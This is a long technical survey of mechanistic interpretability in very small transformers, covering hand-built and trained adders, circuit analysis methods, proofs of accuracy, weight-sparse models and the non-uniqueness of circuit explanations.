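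Much of the gap therefore comes from zeros and repeated values. A designer can set a cell to zero or copy a number from elsewhere, and that cell no longer counts as a parameter. Training rarely produces an exact zero or two equal weights, so every cell counts until someone restricts it. The unused query dimension in MicroAdder accounted for three parameters until Zarechnev removed it. Likewise, four of the five normalisation weights are close in value, so two numbers might replace all five.

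Training may also need spare weights to find a solution at all. AdderBoard offers some support for this, since six of its constructed adders have a width of 2 but none of its trained ones is narrower than 3. Liu's network also offers some support, because it needed 181 parameters to learn a design that takes about ten on paper. However, the step from 74 free parameters to 57 halved the length of training. A wider network may therefore help training find a solution, even if extra free parameters hinder it.

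Zarechnev suggests that soft thresholds account for some of the extra parameters. A designer can make the carry switch on almost instantly, but a steep switch gives training hardly any gradient, as the five-parameter adder showed. MicroAdder has two GELU units (smooth versions of ReLU units), and training with only one got just 60% of digits right. This shows that the carry needs two units, but lokimorty's ten-parameter adder also has two hidden units. The model can also sharpen a soft threshold by scaling up the threshold's input, which needs no extra units. The idea is plausible, but Zarechnev didn't measure how many parameters soft thresholds add.

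Designers also use numbers that training would be unlikely to reach. The constructed adder with 33 parameters relies on attention factors as large as e⁸⁰, and Litzenberger's on place values that span eleven digits. Such numbers help explain why training hasn't produced those two circuits, but not the gap between trained circuits and the smallest designed ones, since Ganesan's five values are 60 or less.

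### When the architecture contains the answer

A simple search could probably find Ganesan's five values. The gain has to be within about 3% of 2, and the angle within about 5% of 36°, or large column sums will give the wrong digit. The other three values can vary widely. If a program drew all five at random, from ranges a few times as wide as the values, roughly one draw in ten thousand should produce a working adder, and a computer could test that many quickly.

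AdderBoard's rules allow trained entries to use evolutionary search, so the result might qualify as a trained adder with five parameters. The gap between trained and constructed adders would then disappear, but only because a designer had already decided where the heads attend, how the carry works and how the answer wraps around after nine, leaving the search to find only numbers that the designer could have worked out.

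The same question applies to Liu's 181-parameter network, which has two blocks, each with a short convolution followed by an MLP. The convolution combines three neighbouring columns and receives both digits of a column together, so the network doesn't have to learn which digits belong together or how far away the relevant columns are. Digits enter as ordinary numbers instead of tokens, because Liu suspects that turning numbers into tokens can delay or prevent learning.

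The output is also a number, and the training loss scores each digit by its distance from that number. This is the same rule as the parabolic read-out, with a scale added. A small scale makes the loss behave like squared error, which worked badly on its own, and a large scale makes it behave like the usual classification loss.

AdderBoard wouldn't accept this network because it has no self-attention. Liu admits that the design may be "a bit cheating" and overfitted to addition, but argues that many problems have the same local structure, including the motion of objects in Newtonian physics. Liu also argues that a good researcher should search over architectures as well as settings. This is a fair defence of short convolutions as a general-purpose layer, but it doesn't justify presenting the digits in pairs, which solves one of the three parts of addition before training starts.

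MicroAdder has some of the same help. Its position vectors label every digit with its column, and its attention depends only on those labels. But the labels don't specify which column to read, so the model had to learn in training that each answer digit depends on the column after the one just written. It also had to learn the spacing of the digits, the evidence for a carry and the point at which to subtract ten.

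## Reading and checking a small circuit completely

When training produces an adder like MicroAdder, two questions remain open: how it computes its answers, and whether they are always right. If a model has few enough possible inputs, someone can run them all and settle the second question without learning anything about the first. Researchers have four main ways of going further:

| Method | What it can establish | Where it falls short |
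|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the paths from input to output | The exact effect of each token on each score, given the attention weights | It stops at an MLP |
| Plot every internal state | What each stage does to any vector it could receive | It needs a width of 2 or 3 |
| Remove or swap parts | Whether a part matters on the inputs someone tried | Other inputs may behave differently |
| Prove a bound | A minimum accuracy over all inputs | The minimum may be far too low to be useful |

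### Multiplying out the paths

In a transformer without MLPs or normalisation, every component only adds to the residual stream, so each score is a sum over routes from an input token to the output. Elhage and colleagues write out this sum for one layer. Let t_i be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position i and zeros elsewhere. The scores at position i are then

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

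The first term is the direct path, which skips attention. The second has a contribution from each head h and each position j that the head reads. The product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for every token, and each entry is how much reading one token changes the score of another.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with one entry for each pair of tokens has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression. They understand the algorithm, but nobody could keep the whole model in mind. An adder with ten tokens has tables of 100 entries, which fit on a page.

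They use eigenvalues to summarise the larger tables. An eigenvector is a combination of tokens that the table turns into a multiple of itself, and the eigenvalue is that multiple. Positive eigenvalues suggest copying, because the tokens raise their own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their models copy. They acknowledge that the measure can mislead. For example, the table with rows (−1, −2) and (4, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, but its first token lowers its own score.

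### Two heads that find the other name

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) reduces the task to three names between two marker tokens. After Ada Ben Ben the answer is Ada, and after Ada Ben Ada it is Ben. With six names there are 60 possible sequences. Every training batch contained all of them, so a model with 100% accuracy is right on every possible input.

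A one-layer model with a single head failed. The multiplied-out tables show that the head attended about equally to both names and that each name raised its own score by a similar amount, so the model gave each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads of size 4, a width of 8 and no MLP, the model got every sequence right.

Adhikari used several tests to find out what the two heads do:

- **Splitting the final vector.** The first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second's along the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding the two cancels the wrong name.
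- **Eigenvalues.** All the first head's value–output eigenvalues were positive, which fits copying. The second head's were mixed.
- **Averaging the names.** When all six names had the same embedding, the first head still read the first two name positions, so its routing depends on position. The second head shifted mostly to the repeated name's position.
- **Training without positions.** Accuracy fell to about 70%.

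According to the attention plots, the first head splits its weight almost equally between the first two names, and the second splits its weight between the repeated name and the name that occurs once. These descriptions can't be exact. Ada Ben Ada and Ben Ada Ben need different answers, but with perfectly even splits, both heads would add up the same two names from the same positions in either case, so the final vectors would be identical. The answer must therefore depend on uneven weights that the rounded description leaves out.

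A designer could solve this task with fixed attention patterns. One head would attend equally to the first two names and copy them, and the other would attend only to the third name and subtract it. This would leave the name that occurs once. Training produced a circuit close to this one, except that the second head's attention pattern depends on the names.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then removed the first layer's contribution from the second layer's queries, values or keys. Accuracy fell by about 100 percentage points for queries, 93 for values and 27 for keys. The second layer clearly uses the first layer's output, but the near-zero accuracy after the change to the queries is worse than guessing between two names. Removing the contribution probably produced vectors unlike any that occurred in training, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much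 information the first layer supplied.

### A model that fits on a plane

Path multiplication cannot continue through an MLP because the MLP's effect on one contribution depends on all the others. In a model of width 2, one can instead plot the MLP's effect on every point it could receive. Mahajne and Moldwin did this for the last-even-number model, in which the token after each plus sign must be the most recent even number.

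Their model has one layer, one head, 12 tokens and a window of 8 positions. It has 250 parameters, 162 of them in the MLP, assuming that only the MLP and the output step have biases. They trained it on 2,000 sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. The loss fell from the start, but the error rate after plus signs stayed near 90% for about 7,500 steps. During that time, the model learned how common each token is and how to tell plus signs from numbers. The error rate then fell almost to zero.

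A token and its position together determine the vector that enters attention, so with 12 tokens and 8 positions there are only 96 such vectors. On the plot, each token appears as a column of eight points, one for each position. The position vectors are small enough that even numbers, odd numbers and plus signs stay in separate groups.

The next plot shows all 96 queries and 96 keys on one plane. The plus-sign queries form a tight group that gives high scores to even numbers in late positions. An even number at position 7 would score highest, but the causal mask hides any number after the plus sign.

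The last plot shows the MLP and the unembedding as one function, with each point of the plane coloured by the token the model would predict from it. In the upper half, no token is strongly predicted. The plus sign is the most likely, which matches the training data, where it had a probability of 0.3 and each number about 0.064. The lower half has a separate zone for each even number. All the plus signs start in the lower half, so their embedding already determines that an even number comes next, though not which one. The value vectors lie in the same order as the zones, so adding the value of a 6 moves a plus sign towards the zone for 6.

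Mahajne and Moldwin read these plots as a six-step procedure. The last column follows the final plus sign in the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, with positions counted from 0.

| Step | What the plots show | In this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encode | Each token and position becomes a point | The plus sign is at position 7 |
| 2. Detect the plus sign | Its query is far from the queries of numbers | The query falls in the plus group |
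| 3. Find the latest even number | Late even numbers have the highest dot products | The 6 at position 4 outscores the 4s at positions 3 and 0 |
| 4. Collect its value | The attention output is close to one value vector | The output is nearly a copy of the 6's value |
| 5. Move the point | The output is added to the plus sign's own point | The point enters the zone for 6 |
| 6. Predict | The zone determines the token | The model writes 6 |

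The plus sign at position 2 goes through the same steps. The only even number before it is the 4 at position 0, so the model predicts 4. The number tokens also receive attention outputs, but these outputs move the tokens towards the upper half, where the model makes no firm prediction.

The plots explain attention better than they explain the MLP. They show which token the MLP and unembedding produce at each point, but not how the 32 hidden units form the boundaries between zones, so Mahajne and Moldwin claim near-complete interpretability only for the attention and embedding pathway. They also analysed only one model, trained from one seed, and another run might arrange the plane differently.

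The model's accuracy was measured on held-out samples, although it is small enough to test exhaustively. About 39 million sequences of up to eight tokens end in a plus sign, and a computer could run the model on all of them. That would show whether the six steps ever fail, for example when two even numbers are adjacent and the head gives some weight to the earlier one.

### Removing and swapping parts of an adder

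Wider models can't be plotted on a plane, so researchers usually test an explanation by intervening on parts of the model. Ablation removes a part's output or replaces it with an average. Activation patching replaces a part's output with the output it produced in a run on a different input. If the explanation is right, researchers should be able to predict the error that each intervention causes.

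An early attempt to explain a trained adder this way is that of Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. Their one-layer model adds five-digit numbers and writes the highest digit first, so it can't get a carry from an answer digit it has already written. They concluded that it works out each middle digit from three columns, with one head for each:

| Column | What the head works out | Possible results |
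|---|---|---|
| The digit's own column | The last digit of the column's sum | 10 |
| One to the right | Whether the sum is ten or more, exactly nine, or less | 3 |
| Two to the right | Whether the sum is ten or more | 2 |

The MLP would then look up the answer among 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez say they haven't proved this last step experimentally.

Their ablations support the rest. The input and answer together take up 18 positions. Ablating the model at any of the first 11 positions, or at the last, barely affected the loss, while ablating it at any of the other six raised the loss several times over. Each of those six ablations mostly spoiled the one answer digit that the model was about to write. On sums without carries, ablating the head for that digit's own column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, but ablating either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

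The explanation also predicts that the model will fail on sums such as 445 + 555, where the carry from the last column passes through two columns that each sum to nine. A model that uses only the two columns to the right misses this carry. Quirke and Barez found high loss on such sums. Liu's three-column scheme has the same weakness.

The expected error rate follows from the algorithm. The model fails when a column sums to ten or more and the next two columns to its left both sum to nine, which has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45%. This pattern can start in any of three columns in a five-digit sum, so the model should get about 1.35% of random sums wrong. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report an accuracy of 99% in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, which is close to this prediction.

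However, they describe the model as using only carries that a single column produces on its own, and they say it answers 555 + 446 with 0901. The 2023 pseudocode would give 0001, and the correct answer is 1001. An adder that never passes a carry through a column that sums to nine would get only about 83% of random five-digit sums right. The 99% figure is therefore evidence for the 2023 account, but the example is evidence for the later one. Running the model on a few hundred sums like 555 + 446 would show which account is correct.

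The later study trained 46 larger models with up to four layers, and 29 of them made fewer than ten errors in a million questions. These models handle long carries by marking each column as carry, no carry or uncertain, then resolving the uncertain ones using columns further right. An automated search found the same set of sub-tasks in all 27 accurate models that could add, though different heads performed them in different models.

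Quirke and colleagues then tested whether the parts they had identified were enough on their own. In one five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 parts and replaced the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 randomly chosen parts. It retained only 62% when they used values from other inputs instead of averages, so the result depends on the type of ablation. A model that also subtracts retained 19% of its accuracy on one kind of subtraction.

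In activation patching, swapping in a different value for the carry that decides a digit changed that digit and no others, while comparable swaps that kept the carry the same left the digit unchanged. Several heads deliver the same carry, so no single part was necessary, and ablating one head at a time can make a carry circuit look unimportant.

### What 10,010 tests can show

Interventions test an explanation and the contest tests answers, both only on chosen inputs. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and Papailiopoulos checks 10,010 of them, including 10,000 random pairs. If a model gets all the random pairs right, its error rate is probably below 0.03%, since a model with that error rate would do so only about 5% of the time. An error rate of 0.03% would still mean about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong sums.

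Better-chosen tests would help catch likely errors, such as missed carries, but not every possible error. Suppose someone takes a perfect adder and adds a head that makes the answer wrong whenever the first number is, say, 4831962075. The contest's random pairs would expose this about once in a million attempts. There are 10¹⁰ such faulty adders, one for each first number, and each test exposes at most one of them, so ruling them all out by testing would take at least 10¹⁰ tests.

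Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, turned this kind of argument into theorems. They define a certificate as a set of inputs with correct answers that only one function in a given class of models can match. Some functions have small certificates, but if the class also includes slightly larger models, every function in the original class can need exponentially many examples. One extra gate is enough for circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. A type of transformer that attends only to its highest-scoring positions needs one extra head and six extra numbers in the residual stream. A certificate must then contain all 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs.

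Allowing a fixed percentage of errors makes certificates much smaller, but a qualifying adder could still be wrong on 10¹⁸ pairs at the contest's 99% threshold.

The theorems concern the worst case, and training might never produce a sabotaged adder. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to judge whether a proposed binary sum is correct. All the models passed checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, each with the right sum and every version of it with one wrong bit. They then tested the models on held-out pairs:

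| Bits per number | Models with errors, out of 150 | Median errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 |

No two of the ten faulty 10-bit models were wrong on the same input. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but finding those examples by random sampling with 95% confidence would take 3,010,601 of the roughly 3.1 million test examples. Errors like these arise in ordinary training, although these models were much larger than the smallest adders.

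### Settling addition with 722 cases

These results apply to someone who sees only inputs and answers. Someone who can also read the weights can do much better, because the weights may show that most of the 10²⁰ pairs are equivalent.

In an adder with the period-11 layout described earlier, one head reads the current column and another reads the previous column along with the answer digit written there. If each head gives equal weight to the digits it reads and represents them as plain numbers, the current column affects the answer only through its sum t, which has 19 possible values, from 0 to 18.

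The previous column also has 19 possible sums. For each one, a correct adder could have written only two digits there, depending on whether a carry came in. If the column's sum is 15, for example, the digit is 5 or 6. This gives 19 × 2 = 38 possible states, and

19 × 38 = 722

combinations for each interior answer digit. To check the adder, one feeds the layers after attention each combination and compares the output with the last digit of t plus the carry.

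Passing all 722 cases proves that whole sums are correct, as long as leakage is small enough. The first answer digit needs no carry. If every digit so far is correct, the previous column is in one of the 38 states, so the next digit is also correct, and the same reasoning applies to each digit after it. States with a wrong earlier digit don't need checking, because a correct adder never reaches them.

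The first answer digit has only 19 possible cases, because the delimiters count as zeros. The second has 361, because no carry comes into the ones column, and the last has 38. If the layers after attention ignore position, these cases are already among the 722. If those layers use position, each position has to be checked separately, for a total of 6,194 cases.

The other premise concerns leakage, the slight effect that the unread digits still have on the scores. Each of the 722 cases has a margin, the gap between the winning digit's score and the next highest. If the worst possible leakage can't close the smallest margin, the unread digits can't change any answer. The hand-built circuit meets this condition at an attention scale of 60, where its worst-case error is about a tenth of what the read-out can tolerate. A full proof would also need to bound the computer's rounding errors.

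The number of cases depends on the embedding. On MicroAdder's arc, the average of two digit vectors depends slightly on the difference between the digits as well as their sum, so the sum alone doesn't determine it. Treating all 100 ordered pairs in each column separately gives 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases, which a computer could still check almost instantly. This approach could work because MicroAdder's attention depends only on position, but someone would first have to measure how much weight its head gives to columns further away.

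The argument fails when routing depends on content. A head that compares tokens could read a_i in one sum and a_7 in another, and because softmax weights add up to one, changing any visible digit can change the weight on all the others. The answer digit could then depend on all 20 input digits, and the 722 cases would no longer cover every sum. The head in the sabotaged adder has to compare digits this way, so checking the routing would reveal it even if testing never did.

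The check can be shorter still because the MLP in the hand-built adder uses only t and the difference between the previous column's sum and its answer digit. There are 19 possible values of t and four of the difference, so 19 × 4 = 76 cases are enough.

### Proofs for models that route by content

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this link between understanding and proof length in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The largest number can be in any position, so the models' routing has to depend on content.

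The trained models all use much the same method. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the head copies whatever it attends to. The margin can be narrow. In the sequence 62 62 63 62, the 63 gets only about 53% of the weight because 62 appears three times.

Gross and colleagues wrote proofs that rely on this explanation to different degrees. Each proof computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all inputs. It assumes that anything the explanation leaves out takes the values that would hurt accuracy most. The table shows three of their 102 proof strategies, with averages over the 151 models.

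| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the model's workings | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | The separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also which numbers get more attention, and that the head copies | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force because it checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. If the model is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it must also be right on those with four. The sub-cubic proof reduces computation by another factor of 16 but guarantees a much lower accuracy. The true accuracy is 99.9% in every row, so the guarantee is lower because the explanation is only approximately true of the weights. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were higher for models that matched the explanation more closely.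 For this reason, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to measure both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

Approximation errors are the main obstacle. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix in the attention calculation separately, the actual errors were small. But a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of errors, and the resulting bound was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. The 722-case argument avoids this problem because an adder's layers after attention, including the MLP, receive so few distinct inputs that a computer can run them exactly on every one.

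Larger models don't have this advantage, and until recently someone had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate these proofs using a crosscoder, which describes a model's internal vectors at many layers with one shared list of features. The proof treats the features as acting separately and puts their interactions in an error term. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the bounds were informative for individual MLP layers but not for the whole model.

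*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to find circuits with provable guarantees that hold over a continuous region of inputs rather than a list of examples. Such software routinely certifies moderately large image-recognition networks, but transformers remain a major challenge.

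## Whether fewer parameters make a model easier to interpret

People who shrink models often expect the result to be easier to understand. This expectation depends on three premises:

1. Fewer free numbers leave less to explain.
2. Each remaining number has one job.
3. The explanation someone finds is the only one that fits the model.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, a model might have only a few parameters that each serve several functions, or a million that each serve one obvious function.

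### Few parameters, used many times

A small parameter count limits what an explanation has to cover. Zarechnev's 57-parameter adder, for example, is far too small to memorise its answers, so it must use some kind of rule. It is also easier to spot weights that do nothing when there are so few.

*AlgZoo* shows that a model with only a few hundred parameters can still be hard to interpret. The Alignment Research Center released this collection of small recurrent networks and transformers, which have 8 to 1,408 parameters each, in January 2026. The largest model that its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 but couldn't fully explain it.

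Under ARC's strict standard for understanding a model, an explanation must let someone estimate the model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without relying on test runs. The simplest example is a ten-parameter network that identifies which of two numbers is smaller. ARC showed that the network's answer depends on a few facts about the weights, such as their signs and whether two coefficients are nearly equal. Checking these facts takes about 40 bits of information and gives an estimated error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate.

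The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers and reports the position of the second largest with 95.3% accuracy. It has 16 hidden neurons and uses the same matrices at each of its ten steps. Writing out a separate copy of each matrix wherever it has an effect would take 2,624 numbers. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, so the number of cases a brute-force explanation must cover grows exponentially with the number of steps. The parameter count doesn't reflect this growth, because an extra step can reuse the matrices that update the hidden neurons.

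ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest positive number before the latest input, and some of the others hold a maximum that leaves out one earlier number. The researchers extended this idea to design a 99% accurate network by hand. It has 22 hidden neurons and 726 parameters by a dense count, which makes it larger than the 16-neuron network they can't fully explain.

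Tying raises the same issue in Zarechnev's adder, which uses a single 2 × 5 matrix P in three roles. Storing a separate copy for each role would add 20 parameters, but every input would still go through the same arithmetic, so an explanation of either version has to cover all three uses.

Some reductions simplify the computation. Setting a weight to zero removes a connection, so there is one less effect to explain. The three-parameter digit arc keeps every connection, but it guarantees that the average of two digit vectors points in a direction that depends only on their sum. A learned table of 20 numbers might come close to having this property, but someone would have to measure how close.

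### One matrix with three jobs

The matrix P is the clearest counterexample to the premise that each number has one job. Take the number in its first row and fourth column, which has three effects:

- It sets how much a digit's first coordinate contributes to the fourth coordinate of the value that attention moves.
- It sets how strongly the MLP's first hidden unit writes to the fourth coordinate of the residual stream.
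- It sets how much that coordinate contributes to the first of the two numbers that the output step compares with the digit arc.

Setting this number to zero would change all three uses, so if accuracy fell, an analyst couldn't tell which use was responsible. To find out, the analyst could make three copies of P and change one at a time, which means adding parameters to make the model easier to study.

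Although this adder has only 57 parameters to inspect, it isn't clear how it carries. In the introduction to the write-up, Zarechnev says that a single-layer model can't pass carries along through its earlier answer digits and must work them out from the input digits. A later section says that when the model had to reuse weights, training produced a "qualitatively different" mechanism that passes carries along through the answer digits. Someone could test the second account by replacing the last answer digit with a wrong one and checking whether the next digit changes as that account predicts.

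### Training models that are mostly zeros

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, gave their models very many possible connections and allowed only a few to be non-zero. This is almost the opposite of using each number in more places.

The models, which Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI, are similar to GPT-2 and predict Python code. After each training step, the training program keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of zeros rises gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is still nonzero in the sparsest models. Most of the models have eight layers and a width of 2,048. Each neuron can read from or write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many coordinates.

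The models have separate input and output embedding tables, and a dense table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. Both choices would be odd if the goal were the smallest possible model. The dense table has an entry for every pair of tokens, but each entry has an obvious meaning, and the sparse weights no longer have to store the same information.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it while everything else was frozen at its average value. They then counted the edges in this circuit, which are the non-zero weights connecting its remaining parts. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same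 loss on ordinary Python text.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark.

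Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages a signal from every opening bracket in the text so far, and a later head applies a threshold to the result. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would raise it. Both changes made the full model predict the wrong ending. A correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a circuit's small size.

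When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed but allowed fewer of them to be non-zero, the circuits became smaller but the model got worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. The wider model has more ways to place the same number of connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

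Widening also makes the model's description longer. Specifying which cells are non-zero takes about 5 bits per non-zero weight if one cell in ten is non-zero, and about 11 bits if one in 1,000 is. A model that is easier to interpret can therefore have a longer description.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

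### Testing whether a weight has one job

A small circuit doesn't prove that each weight has only one function. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges in its four main components, so the other 32 must do something else or nothing.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights across all kinds of text a model normally processes. They set one MLP weight to zero, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python functions describing where these changes occurred. For one weight in the Python model, the best function checked whether the current word was "import" or "from".

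They then tested each function by restoring the weight only at positions where, according to the function, the weight mattered. This had to undo at least 75% of the damage, while restoring the weight at all other positions could undo no more than 25%. A function also failed if it applied to more than half of all positions. The last column shows how many non-zero weights passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

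| Model | Share of weights that are zero | Non-zero weights with one reliable description |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | About 99% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same stories and architecture | None required | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | None required | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights failed even in the sparse models. Some of them may have only one role, because the functions could only check nearby tokens and so couldn't describe, for example, a weight that matters whenever the text is about a person. The functions also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

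The choice of unit matters because a true description of a neuron can hide differences between its input weights. One neuron seemed to detect numbers, but its nine input weights had different descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Weights that do no useful work

Turner and colleagues studied interference weights, which are connections that serve no useful function, in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a more interpretable approximation made of 4,096 features, then multiplied the matrices along every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. The products are called virtual weights because the model uses these connections without storing them separately. There are about 331 million of them, more than 100 for each original parameter.

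For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the piece "IN", but the largest direct connection from "IN" supports "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. Other paths through the model usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each connection. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, and its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. For a direct connection of strength w to an output token with probability p, effectiveness is approximately

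½ w² p(1 − p)

averaged over the training text. Suppose one connection has strength 3 but supports a token with a probability of one in a million, while another has strength 1 and supports a token with a probability of 20%. The first scores about 0.0000045 and the second 0.08, so the weaker connection is nearly 18,000 times as effective. Looking for the largest weights would therefore be a poor way to find the ones that matter.

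Turner and colleagues could remove the least effective 70% of virtual weights while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 nats and still left about 50 million connections, 17 times as many as the model has parameters. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Filtering out interference therefore didn't make the model simple enough to read, and they suspect that they need a better set of features.

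Interference is a side effect of representing many tokens and features in a narrow residual stream. This model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256, so each number in its embedding table affects 4,096 direct connections, one to each possible output token. Training can't correct the connection from "IN" to "utions" without disturbing others. Making a model narrower removes parameters but tends to increase this interference.

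Small adders can have the same problem. For example, the direct path through a tied parabolic table favours 9 after almost every digit. But these models are small enough for a person to check all 100 direct connections between the ten digits.

### Many models for the same task

Even if each parameter had only one role, there might be several good explanations of how models perform a task. The simplest reason is that training can find different solutions, so an explanation of one model may be wrong for another.

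*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies this with sequences of nested brackets. After `( [ ] {`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `}`. The natural explanation is that the model keeps something like a stack, with a head that attends to the most recent unclosed bracket.

They proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't have to work this way, even with a minimal first layer that passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Under mild conditions, the second layer can predict sequences of any length perfectly if matching brackets cancel out in its attention output. Attention can even give every earlier token the same weight.

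The sequence `( [ ] {` shows how uniform attention can work. Each opening bracket adds a vector for its type and depth, and the matching closing bracket subtracts the same vector. The vectors for the square brackets cancel, leaving those for the round bracket at depth 1 and the curly bracket at depth 2. The MLP picks the deeper bracket and predicts `}`. The attention pattern doesn't reveal this computation, because it would be the same for any sequence of the same length.

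Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their attention patterns on the same input. The average was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't have the attention patterns expected of a model using a stack.

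They also proved that any single weight matrix can be misleading on its own, since two transformers that compute different functions can share it. These results count against methods that examine one component at a time, but they don't rule out understanding a particular model by studying all its components together.

### Many explanations of the same model

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found the more serious problem that a single trained model can have many explanations. They used networks small enough to try every possible explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It would have 25 parameters if every neuron had a bias, less than half as many as Zarechnev's adder.

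They tested parts of this network as complete networks and found 85 such parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. They then asked which logical operation each neuron could be performing. Several readings often fitted the same neurons. For example, a network might compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Each circuit had about 536 consistent readings on average, for a total of 45,543.

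Smaller networks had fewer explanations. The median number of explanations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five, while the number of parameters would have grown only from 15 to 51. However, none of the networks had exactly one explanation. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't reliably identify a single explanation either, because very different explanations could be almost equally simple.

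The problem is probably less severe for adders than for XOR. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, and many different circuits can get all four right. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. An adder has to handle hundreds of combinations of digits and carries, which should rule out many more explanations.

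*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits also appear not to be unique beyond toy networks, in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups that could produce the same answer were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident. Removing neurons by setting them to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

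### Small circuits that mislead

A search for small circuits can produce an explanation that doesn't describe the original model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiments of Gao and colleagues on models trained on simple stories. As expected, sparse models usually had smaller circuits, which looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits matched what the full models were doing.

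In one test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her", referring to the first person. The two people in the examples used for pruning always had different genders, so a circuit could get the right answer by matching the first name's gender or choosing the opposite of the second's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it couldn't have been using the same method as the circuits that failed.

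Pruning also changed how parts of the model worked. In a simpler pronoun task, the full model relied on a head that attended strongly to the person's name. The pruned circuit still got the right answer, but it attended equally to every token and kept only values that were large for names.

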